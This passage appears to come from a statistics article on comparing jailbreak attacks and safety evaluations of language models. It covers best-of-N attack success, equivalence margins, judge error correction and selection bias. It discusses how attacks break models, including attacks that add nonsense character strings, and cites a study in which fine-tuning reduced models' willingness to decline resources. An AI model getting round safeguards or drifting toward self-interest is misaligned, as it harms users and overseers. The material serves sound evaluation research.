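| Both attacks succeed only on the same tenth of goals | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| The stronger attack can break 12% of goals, the weaker 10% | 10.0% | 12.0% | 2.0 |

Repeating an attack doesn't help on goals that it can never break or has already broken. In the third row, the attacks have a 1.0% and a 1.2% chance per attempt on the goals they can break, so 1,000 attempts are enough for both to break nearly all of those goals. In the fourth row, each attack has a 1% chance per attempt on the goals it can break, and the remaining gap comes from goals that only the stronger attack can break.

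The average chance per attempt can't be calculated from a best-of-100 rate alone either. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an experiment with 50 plain requests, each repeated 100 times. Manual inspection found at least one harmful answer for about 42% of the requests. The average chance per attempt could be as low as 0.54%, if all requests were equally hard, or as high as 42%, if some always succeeded and the others never did. The paper therefore warns against treating the best-of-100 rate as an estimate of the chance per attempt.

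### Estimating success at large budgets

The second row of the table uses a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the goals' success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of goals still unbroken after $N$ attempts is then approximately

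$$1-S(N)\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When $\alpha$ is small, many goals have chances close to zero, so success rises slowly. With $\alpha=0.2$, as in the table, doubling a large number of attempts reduces the unbroken share by only 13%. One passage in the paper says that a small $\alpha$ makes success rise quickly, but its formulas imply the opposite.

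Feng and colleagues tested the model on 159 goals with three attacks, two targets and two judges. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which gives each goal its observed success rate, had an average error of 12.04 points. It assigns a rate of zero to every goal without a success in 100 attempts, so it tends to predict too few successes.

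Even the better method isn't precise enough to compare two similar attacks. Its largest error was 6 points, about as large as the biggest gap in the table above. The errors for two attacks might partly cancel, but the paper doesn't test predictions of paired differences. A claim about a small gap at 1,000 attempts therefore needs a test with that many attempts.

Results from a single attempt can even rank two attacks or targets in the wrong order. In the same study, one attack had a lower success rate than another at one attempt but had overtaken it by 15, and at 1,000 it led by 92.6% to 75.2%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found a similar reversal between two target models. It sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries, and the model that initially answered fewer queries harmfully lost that advantage after 1,000 responses per query.

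Some researchers care more about reliability than about a single success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a query as broken only if all $k$ attempts succeed, so success rates fall as $k$ grows. Small differences in the per-attempt success rate grow most when success is nearly certain. If attempts are independent, per-attempt rates of 99.0% and 99.2% become 36.6% and 44.8% when all 100 attempts must succeed.

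The size and direction of the difference between attacks A and B depend on how many of the five runs must succeed. If all five must succeed, A breaks 480 goals and B breaks 427, because B fails once on 53 of the goals A breaks. B then trails by 4.4 points instead of 0.5. If one success is enough, B leads by 1.9 points. The half-point deficit alone is therefore not enough to tell whether B is much worse, slightly worse or better for a given purpose.

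### Four outcomes and how to word them

A confidence interval answers two separate questions: whether it excludes zero, and whether it lies within the margin. With a margin of 1 point in both directions, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Example of a 95% interval (points) | Correct wording |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved and within the margin | −0.78 to −0.22 | "B is weaker than A, by less than 1 point." |
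| Unresolved and within the margin | −0.4 to +0.3 | "We found no clear difference, and any difference is smaller than 1 point." |
| Resolved but not within the margin | −1.6 to −0.4 | "B is weaker than A, and the loss may exceed 1 point." |
| Unresolved and not within the margin | −1.03 to +0.03 | "The data don't establish whether B is weaker, or whether any loss is below 1 point." |

The first interval is B's result for the six tested datasets, and the last is its result for new datasets. The other two are invented examples. If the whole interval in the third row lay below −1, the correct wording would be "B is weaker than A by more than 1 point."

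Papers often describe the last outcome as "comparable performance", but that is correct only for the first two. "Significantly weaker" is true of the first outcome, but readers who see only those words can't tell that outcome from the third.

### A difference that is both significant and equivalent

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports the first outcome for two comparisons. The study tested whether scaffolds, programs that guide a language model through extra steps, change its scores on safety tests. It covered six models and four tests, with 60,112 scored answers and a preregistered margin of 2 points. With direct prompting, 75.9% of answers were safe. One scaffold let the model use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticize the first answer.

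These two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. Both differences had a p-value of 0.017 after correction for three comparisons. Their 90% intervals, −1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28, lay within the margin, so both scaffolds were equivalent to direct prompting. A third scaffold, which split each question into parts, lowered the share by 7.3 points, well outside the margin.

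Gringras calls the effect of the tool scaffold practically negligible but also gives its "number needed to harm" as 133, meaning one extra unsafe answer for every 133 questions, or about 7,500 per million. Whether that is negligible depends on how many questions people ask and how harmful each unsafe answer is. The 2-point margin would have allowed up to 20,000 extra unsafe answers per million.

The pooled result also averages over large differences between tests. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and test were equivalent within 2 points. The scaffold with the critic raised scores by 4.1 points on a test of truthfulness and by 2.1 on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It was equivalent to direct prompting on a test of refusals. For the average to fall by 0.8 points, its score on the fourth test, of social bias, must have fallen by roughly 7 to 9 points. A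 different mix of questions could therefore have reversed the pooled result.

The effect also varied by model. On the sycophancy test, the scaffold that split questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average across models rose by 0.4 points, which wasn't significant.

The intervals come from a bootstrap that redraws test questions, so they apply to new questions for the same six models. The tool scaffold's effect ranged from −2.8 to +2.4 points across models. Treating the six models as a sample gives a 90% $t$ interval of −2.4 to +0.9, which includes zero and extends beyond the margin. The tool scaffold therefore moves from the first outcome to the fourth when the conclusion is meant to cover new models, just as B does with datasets. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was −0.4 points and no longer significant (p = 0.109).

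### How to state the size

The difference in percentage points should come first, with both success rates beside it. It needs no assumptions about repeated attempts, and readers can compare it directly with the margin. Other scales add information:

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Ratio of success rates | Extra successes per 10,000 attempts | Extra attempts the weaker attack needs to match |
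|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.0% against 39.5% (A and B) | 0.5 | 1.013 | 50 | About 30% |
| 0.12% against 0.10% | 0.02 | 1.20 | 2 | About 20% |

The ratio makes the same difference in percentage points look more important when successes are rare than when they are common. "20% more successes" is accurate for the second comparison, but readers need the percentage points to know that this means two more successes in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying the difference in points by 100 gives the number of additional successes per 10,000 attempts, which helps readers who need to picture the consequences.

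Extra budget is the most practical scale for choosing an attack, but it depends on which goals remain unbroken. The 20% figure for the second comparison is correct if all goals are equally hard. For the first comparison, suppose that the success rates observed on each goal are the true ones. After one attempt per goal, B has broken 474 goals on average, six fewer than A. B never succeeds on most of the remaining 726, so a second attempt works only 1.7% of the time. B would need about 360 further attempts to gain six goals, bringing its total to 30% more than A's 1,200. If B had a 39.5% chance on every goal, it would need only about 15 further attempts.

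Standardized effect sizes are less useful. Cohen's $d$ divides a difference by a standard deviation, but a paired study has more than one to choose from. The scores of A and B each have a standard deviation of about 49 points, while their paired differences have a standard deviation of 5 points. The same half-point deficit therefore gives a $d$ of 0.01 or 0.10, depending on which standard deviation is used.

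Shares of variance can also mislead, because they depend on squared effects. In an example from Funder and Ozer, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel but explains four times as much of the variance in winnings (80% versus 20%). Gringras reports that the choice of test explains about 33 times as much variance in safety as the choice of scaffold. On the unsquared scale that Funder and Ozer recommend, the ratio is about 6.

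### A new attack with gains of about a point

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a new attack on image classifiers and reports small average gains over two established attacks. Across two datasets and six limits on the size of the change to an image, the average gains were 1.37 and 0.80 points under one way of measuring the change, and 0.93 and 0.49 under another. The paper reports no confidence intervals for success rates and no repeats with different seeds, and it gives a measure of spread only for running times.

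The published overlaps allow a paired test for one comparison. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, the new attack succeeded on 58.79% and the stronger of the two established attacks on 57.28%. The new attack broke 151 images (1.51% of the test set) that the established one missed. This equals the whole difference in success rates, so the established attack broke no images that the new one missed. The 95% interval for the gain is 1.27 to 1.75 percentage points. The gain is clearly resolved for new images and the same classifier, but a single run can't show how it varies with the seed.

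The difference in step budgets makes this gain look more important. In the paper's tuning experiments, the new attack reached 58.34% after 20 steps, while the established attack reached 57.28% after 500. The established attack would need more than 25 times as many steps to match the new one, if it could match it at all. Liu and colleagues tuned the new attack on these same images, but even the worst of the three settings tested at 20 steps reached 58.10%.

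Averages over budgets are less reliable evidence. Liu and colleagues state that their attack has the highest success rate at every budget, but in their results it trails the stronger established attack in 12 of 24 comparisons. All 12 deficits occur where the established attack succeeds on more than 92% of images, and the largest is 0.53 points. Three of them amount to one or two images and couldn't be significant however much the two attacks' successes overlap. The largest gain is 3.26 points, so the averages of 0.80 and 0.49 points combine clear gains at small budgets with slight losses at large ones.

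The size of the lead also depends on which attack is the reference. Against four defenses on CIFAR-10, the new attack led the stronger established attack by an average of 4.23 points for one type of classifier. A third established attack did better against three of these defenses. The new attack's average lead over the best existing attack on each defense was 1.57 points.

Liu and colleagues also compare their attack with an established combination of several attacks. Their attack was 0.25 points weaker on average but used only 15–20% of the computation. They call the two comparable, which is a noninferiority claim. The saving could well justify a loss that small, but the paper gives neither the margin nor the interval needed to support the claim.

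### A model report for attacks A and B

A complete report should let readers identify the population, the clusters, the number of seeds, the budget, the interval method and the margin. For the invented example, with new datasets as the main target and a margin of 1 point, it could read:

> We compared attacks A and B on 1,200 goals from 6 datasets, with 5 separately seeded runs per goal and attack. Each run allowed one attempt, and the same judge scored both attacks. Attack B succeeded in 39.5% of runs and attack A in 40.0%, a paired difference of −0.5 percentage points, or 50 fewer successes per 10,000 attempts. The 95% interval for new datasets of this kind is −1.03 to +0.03 points, or 103 fewer to 3 more successes per 10,000 attempts ($t$ interval with datasets as clusters, 5 degrees of freedom). We set a noninferiority margin of 1 point before the runs. The data don't establish whether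 B is weaker on new datasets, or whether any loss there is below the margin.

The table should have a row for the main target and can have a second row for the six tested datasets:

| Population | B − A (points) | 95% interval | Interval method | Clusters | Goals × seeds | Budget | Margin (points) | Resolved? | Noninferior at 2.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New datasets | −0.5 | −1.03 to +0.03 | $t$, 5 degrees of freedom | 6 datasets | 1,200 × 5 | 1 attempt | 1.0 | No | Not shown |
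| The six datasets tested | −0.5 | −0.78 to −0.22 | Paired, normal | 1,200 goals | 1,200 × 5 | 1 attempt | 1.0 | Yes, B weaker | Yes |

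## When the measurement itself produces a small difference

The intervals in the report on A and B allow for chance, such as an unlucky set of seeds or datasets, but not for bias, an error that pushes every repetition of the study in the same direction. Testing more goals reduces random error but not bias. A sceptic can therefore argue that a very small resolved difference comes from how researchers measured it rather than from the attacks.

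Suppose the scoring makes B look 0.6 points weaker than it is. With the example's standard deviation of 5 points, a 95% interval from 25 goals is nearly 4 points wide, so it would still contain the true difference about 91% of the time. Coverage falls to 78% with 100 goals and to about 1% with 1,200.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't matter if the bias is much smaller than the difference. Researchers can answer it by measuring the bias, and the difficulty of doing so depends mainly on the judge. In attacks on image classifiers, the judge usually just compares the classifier's answer with the correct label, but in attacks on language models it has to classify free-text responses as harmful or not, and it makes mistakes.

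### How judge errors change a difference

Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of true successes that it counts as successes, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of true failures that it counts as successes. If the true success rate is $\pi$, the observed rate is on average

$$q=s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)=f+(s-f)\,\pi.$$

If the judge has the same $s$ and $f$ for both attacks, the difference is

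$$q_B-q_A=(s-f)(\pi_B-\pi_A).$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the observed difference is 0.85 times the true difference. B's observed deficit of 0.5 points would correspond to a true deficit of 0.59 points. The p-value doesn't change, because the correction multiplies the estimate and its standard error by the same factor.

But the shrinkage makes it easier to pass a noninferiority test, since a true loss of 1 point appears as a loss of 0.85 points. The analyst should divide the confidence limits by $s-f$ before comparing them with the margin. For the six tested datasets, this moves B's lower limit from −0.78 to −0.92, so B still passes with a margin of 1 point. It would fail if $s-f$ were below 0.78.

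Errors that differ between the attacks can create a difference from nothing. If both attacks have the same true rate $\pi$,

$$q_B-q_A=(s_B-s_A)\,\pi+(f_B-f_A)(1-\pi).$$

If two attacks have the same true success rate of 40% and sensitivity is equal for both, false-positive rates of 0.06 for one attack's outputs and 0.05 for the other's produce a spurious difference of $0.01\times0.6$, or 0.6 points, which is larger than the difference between A and B.

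Larger budgets can make this worse, because every attempt is another chance for a false positive. Suppose the judge's errors are independent across attempts, and its false-positive rate is 0.05 for one attack and 0.06 for the other. Among goals that neither attack can break, it would wrongly count 40.1% as broken by the first attack and 46.1% as broken by the second after ten attempts. The spurious difference on those goals grows from 1 percentage point with one attempt to 6 with ten.

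Chouldechova and colleagues show that equal overall accuracy doesn't prevent this problem. In their example, an attack succeeds half the time against each of two target systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. The observed success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. From these figures, the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate work out to 76% and 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second.

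Chouldechova and colleagues also collect reports of such errors from other studies. Two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Target models sometimes hallucinate answers that judges count as successes. Attacks that add strings of nonsense characters may cause more of these answers, which would inflate the attacks' success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack.

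Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, is more optimistic about judges. The study measures whether further training changes a model's behavior, such as its willingness to turn down resources it doesn't need, and uses another language model to label the answers. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after training.

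In the formula above, only the additive part cancels; the factor $s-f$ remains. In one of Kaplan's checks, the judge labeled 77% of a set of harmful medical answers as harmful and none of the correct ones, so $s-f$ was 0.77. According to this judge, one model trained only on harmful advice gave harmful answers to 54% of medical questions. If the judge was equally sensitive to that model's answers, the true share was about 70%.

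Researchers also need to check the assumption that errors are equal. This assumption is more plausible for two variants of one attack, whose responses probably look alike, than for two unrelated attacks.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If researchers know $s$ and $f$, they can solve the first formula for the true rate:

$$\hat\pi=\frac{\hat q-f}{s-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges. With $s=0.90$ and $f=0.05$ for both attacks, the corrected rates are 41.2% for A and 40.6% for B. If $f$ were 0.04 for B's outputs, B's corrected rate would be 41.3%, slightly higher than A's.

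The correction therefore needs separate values of $s$ and $f$ for each attack, and estimating them takes many human labels. To detect a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 6% with 80% power, reviewers would have to label about 8,100 failed runs per attack. The example has only about 3,600 per attack, and if reviewers labeled all of them, the judge would be unnecessary for those runs.

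Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the judge's bias could be measured. On math questions, one model was actually 0.3 points ahead, but one judge's raw verdicts put the other ahead by 4.6 points. The value of $s-f$ was 0.40 for one model's answers and 0.52 for the other's. The 95% interval for this gap included zero, so a check for unequal errors could easily have missed it. On biology questions, correcting both models with the same $s$ and $f$ gave a confident result with the wrong sign.

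A team that wants only to show that a rate is below some limit has an easier task. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's rate of bad responses is below a tolerance $r$. They convert the tolerance to the judge's scale, $t=f+(s-f)r$, and require the observed rate to be below

$$t-1.645\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{n_J}+\frac{r^2\,s(1-s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-r)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}.$$

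Here $n_J$ is the number of responses that only the judge has scored, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of bad and good responses in a smaller set with human labels. The last two terms account for the uncertainty in $s$ and $f$.

One of their simulations uses 10,000 judged responses, 100 human labels and a tolerance of 25%. With $s=0.90$, $f=0.05$ and 25 bad responses among the 100, the observed rate would have to be below 22.2% to pass the test. About 97% of the variance under the root comes from the 100 human labels, so judging more responses would hardly help. On the scale of true rates, the standard error is 2.9 points, compared with 4.3 from the human labels alone. This improvement is useful for testing a tolerance of 25%, but the standard error is still far too large for measuring a difference of half a point.

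Feng and colleagues call their error control a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the numbers of labels grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may fail with rare events or very few labels. They also found that prediction-powered inference, an alternative method, typically had more power.

Prediction-powered inference adds a correction to the judge's average. In its simplest form, for a paired comparison, it is

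$$\hat d=\bar d_{\text{judge, all goals}}+\overline{\left(d_{\text{human}}-d_{\text{judge}}\right)}_{\text{labeled goals}}.$$

This correction works even if the judge treats the attacks differently, provided the labeled goals are a random sample, but it adds noise. Suppose each attack has one run per goal, and the judge is wrong about exactly one of the two responses on 4% of goals. The correction then has a standard deviation of about 20 points across goals, so labeling 300 goals gives it a standard error of 1.2 points, eight times the standard error of B − A on the fixed datasets.

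*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces such noise by restricting the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. This introduces a minor bias, which could still matter when the difference is half a point.

For A and B, reviewers could start with the 760 responses to the 76 goals on which the scores differ. This would catch false disagreements but not real ones that the judge missed, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the other 1,124 goals. If they checked 300 and found no missed disagreements, up to 1% of the 1,124 could still have one, by the rule of three. In the worst case, that could hide nearly another percentage point of difference between A and B.

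### Variation between judges and prompts

Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions as sources of error. In its safety and ideology applications, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that included variation from these sources. On a safety benchmark, differences involving the judge made up 73% of the variance of the average score.

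Adding more items doesn't reduce the error that comes from the measurement itself. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, the ordinary 95% interval had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons but only 78% coverage with 2,000.

These figures don't carry over directly to paired differences. A strict judge lowers the success rates of both attacks, and much of that effect cancels in B − A. The remaining variation comes from disagreement between judges about how much better one attack is than the other. Messing acknowledges that the model doesn't account for judges that treat the tested systems differently.

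Researchers can measure this disagreement by having several judges score the same stored responses. Suppose three judges give values for B − A of −0.5, −0.9 and +0.1 points (invented numbers), which average −0.43. If we treat the three judges as a sample of possible judges, disagreement between them alone gives this average a standard error of 0.29, twice the example's standard error for new goals from the same datasets.

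### Selection exaggerates small effects

Even an unbiased measurement gives biased results if researchers publish only the differences that reach significance. Suppose the true difference equals one standard error. An estimate then has to be almost twice the true difference to be significant, so the significant estimates are all too large. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio in 2014. For normally distributed estimates and a two-sided 5% test, the values are:

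| True difference, in standard errors | Chance of significance | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 1% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 | Almost none |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 | Almost none |

With the standard error of 0.207 for new datasets, a true deficit of 0.2 points would appear as about 0.5 points on average in the studies where it reached significance. The true difference behind a published half-point difference could therefore easily be much smaller. The exaggeration disappears if researchers publish every comparison they run.

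Choosing the best of several results has a similar effect. If $K$ versions are equally good and their measured scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score is too high by

$$E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)]\,\sigma$$

on average, where the $Z$ values are standard normal. This is $1.16\,\sigma$ for five versions and $1.54\,\sigma$ for ten. A single run of B over all 1,200 goals has a standard deviation of 0.325 points between reruns. An author who reported the best of five runs instead of their average would make B look 0.38 points stronger, which would hide most of its deficit. Picking the best budget afterwards exaggerates the result in the same way.

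Messing applied the formula to a real case: a developer tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. With one judge and one prompt in place of human voters, selecting the best of the 27 scores would add about 56 points on the site's Elo scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the gain to 32 points.

Tuning an attack on the test goals involves the same selection, because part of the winning settings' score comes from chance successes on those goals. Researchers should tune on separate goals and use the test goals once. Feng and colleagues similarly warn against choosing a judge on the labeled data that will later calibrate it, unless the analysis corrects for the number of judges tried.

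Unequal tuning effort causes a bias that testing on new goals can't remove. Suppose two attacks are equally strong on average, and each attack's true strength varies across settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. A team that picks the truly best of ten settings for its new attack and runs the reference attack with one arbitrary setting will see an advantage of about 1.5 points. The advantage is real for those two configurations and would appear again on new goals, but it comes from the tuning. Giving both attacks the same number of trial settings and the same tuning goals avoids this bias.

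### Null runs and known differences

A null run compares an attack with itself. The true difference is zero, so the result shows how far apart two measurements can be when nothing has changed. Kaplan had 40 versions of two models answer every question twice. On questions about self-interest, a version's two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the average difference was 0.6 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which is the 5% expected by chance.

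The test is reassuring for the effects of 10 points or more that Kaplan studied, but not for an effect as small as B's deficit. If the 40 differences were independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, their average would have a standard error of about 0.5, so it would be consistent with no bias or with a bias of more than a point. Forty comparisons are also too few to verify the 5%, since the Clopper-Pearson interval for 2 out of 40 is 0.6% to 17%.

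If B were compared with itself, with five new runs per goal each time, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. Ruling out a bias of more than 0.1 points would take about 16 such comparisons, assuming the observed average difference was close to zero.

Null runs can reveal software faults, effects of the running order and standard errors that are too small, but not a judge that treats A's outputs differently from B's, because both sides of a null run have the same kind of output. Kaplan presents the null test as direct evidence that the judge's errors cancel, but it supports that claim only when nothing has changed.

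A positive control is a comparison with a known difference. Kaplan trained models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share of harmful ones, so the size of the intervention was known. In a model that reasoned before answering, training on only harmful answers, compared with training on correct ones, lowered the share of acceptable answers about self-interest by 12 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 17).

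A control should produce a difference about as large as the one researchers hope to measure, because a procedure that detects 12 points can still miss half a point. To create such a control for attack A, researchers can replace it with a plain request in some runs. If A succeeds 40% of the time and plain requests succeed 10% of the time, making this replacement in one of every 60 runs, chosen at random, lowers the expected success rate by 0.5 points. The procedure should detect that loss, within its stated error.

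### Drift and the order of runs

If a team runs attack A one week and attack B the next, any change in the target between the two runs looks like a difference between the attacks. Companies can update a model without changing its name. Kaplan found that readings of even an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. Some of Kaplan's comparisons used different servers, and the intervals for those comparisons don't include this variation.

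The team can avoid most of this by interleaving the runs, so that A and B try each goal one after the other on the same server, in random order. A steady drift then affects both attacks equally on average. A fixed order protects less, because anything that favors the second run on a goal always favors the same attack.

Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026), in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, tested whether two speech-recognition systems make fewer mistakes when the prompt includes the names and places in a recording. They used 19 sides of old interview cassettes and preregistered their analysis. For one system, the median change in the word error rate was +0.6 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +1.0. The conditions usually ran within about 90 seconds of each other, which limits slow drift, but they always ran in the same order, which could still have affected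 the results.

A week later, Cochran and colleagues repeated four of the sides five times, with a balanced order of conditions. The 20 differences between the full prompt and no prompt had a median of +0.2 points, but the middle half ranged from −1.9 to +2.7, and the extremes were −10.2 and +25.0. They conclude that one transcription per condition can't reliably distinguish effects of this size from noise.

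Variation between reruns partly averages out over recordings, so it doesn't by itself make a small average effect undetectable. If those 20 differences were roughly normal and their spread were typical, the median over 19 sides would have a standard error of about 1 point. An effect of 0.6 points would be too small to detect with 19 sides, but it might be detectable with many more recordings. This estimate is rough because Cochran and colleagues chose the four sides after seeing the first results.

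Their study also used a biased standard, because a volunteer had made the reference transcripts by correcting drafts from the same two systems. One system had a median lead of 18.8 points on recordings where the volunteer had started from that system's drafts, and 12.8 points where the volunteer had started from the other's. The recordings differed in other ways too, so the drafts may not explain the whole difference between these leads. But a lead in both groups is much better evidence of a real advantage than a single average would be.

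### A second judge and fresh goals

A second judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kaplan rescored the main answers with a model from another family, on a scale from 1 to 7, and found the same main effects, though the second judge missed one change that the first had detected. When the first judge scored 600 answers twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. That figure measures consistency, not accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake both times. Two language models can also share a weakness, so some human labels are still necessary.

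Testing on new goals protects against selection effects. Kaplan first tested seven kinds of behavior and found a drop of about 18 points on self-interest, with an interval from 7 to 30. Because Kaplan chose to study self-interest further on the basis of that result, Kaplan wrote new questions for the main experiment, and the drop shrank to 12 points. The first interval is wide enough that chance alone could explain the change, but some shrinkage is expected after selection. For a difference as small as B's, the team should report the estimate from the new goals alone.
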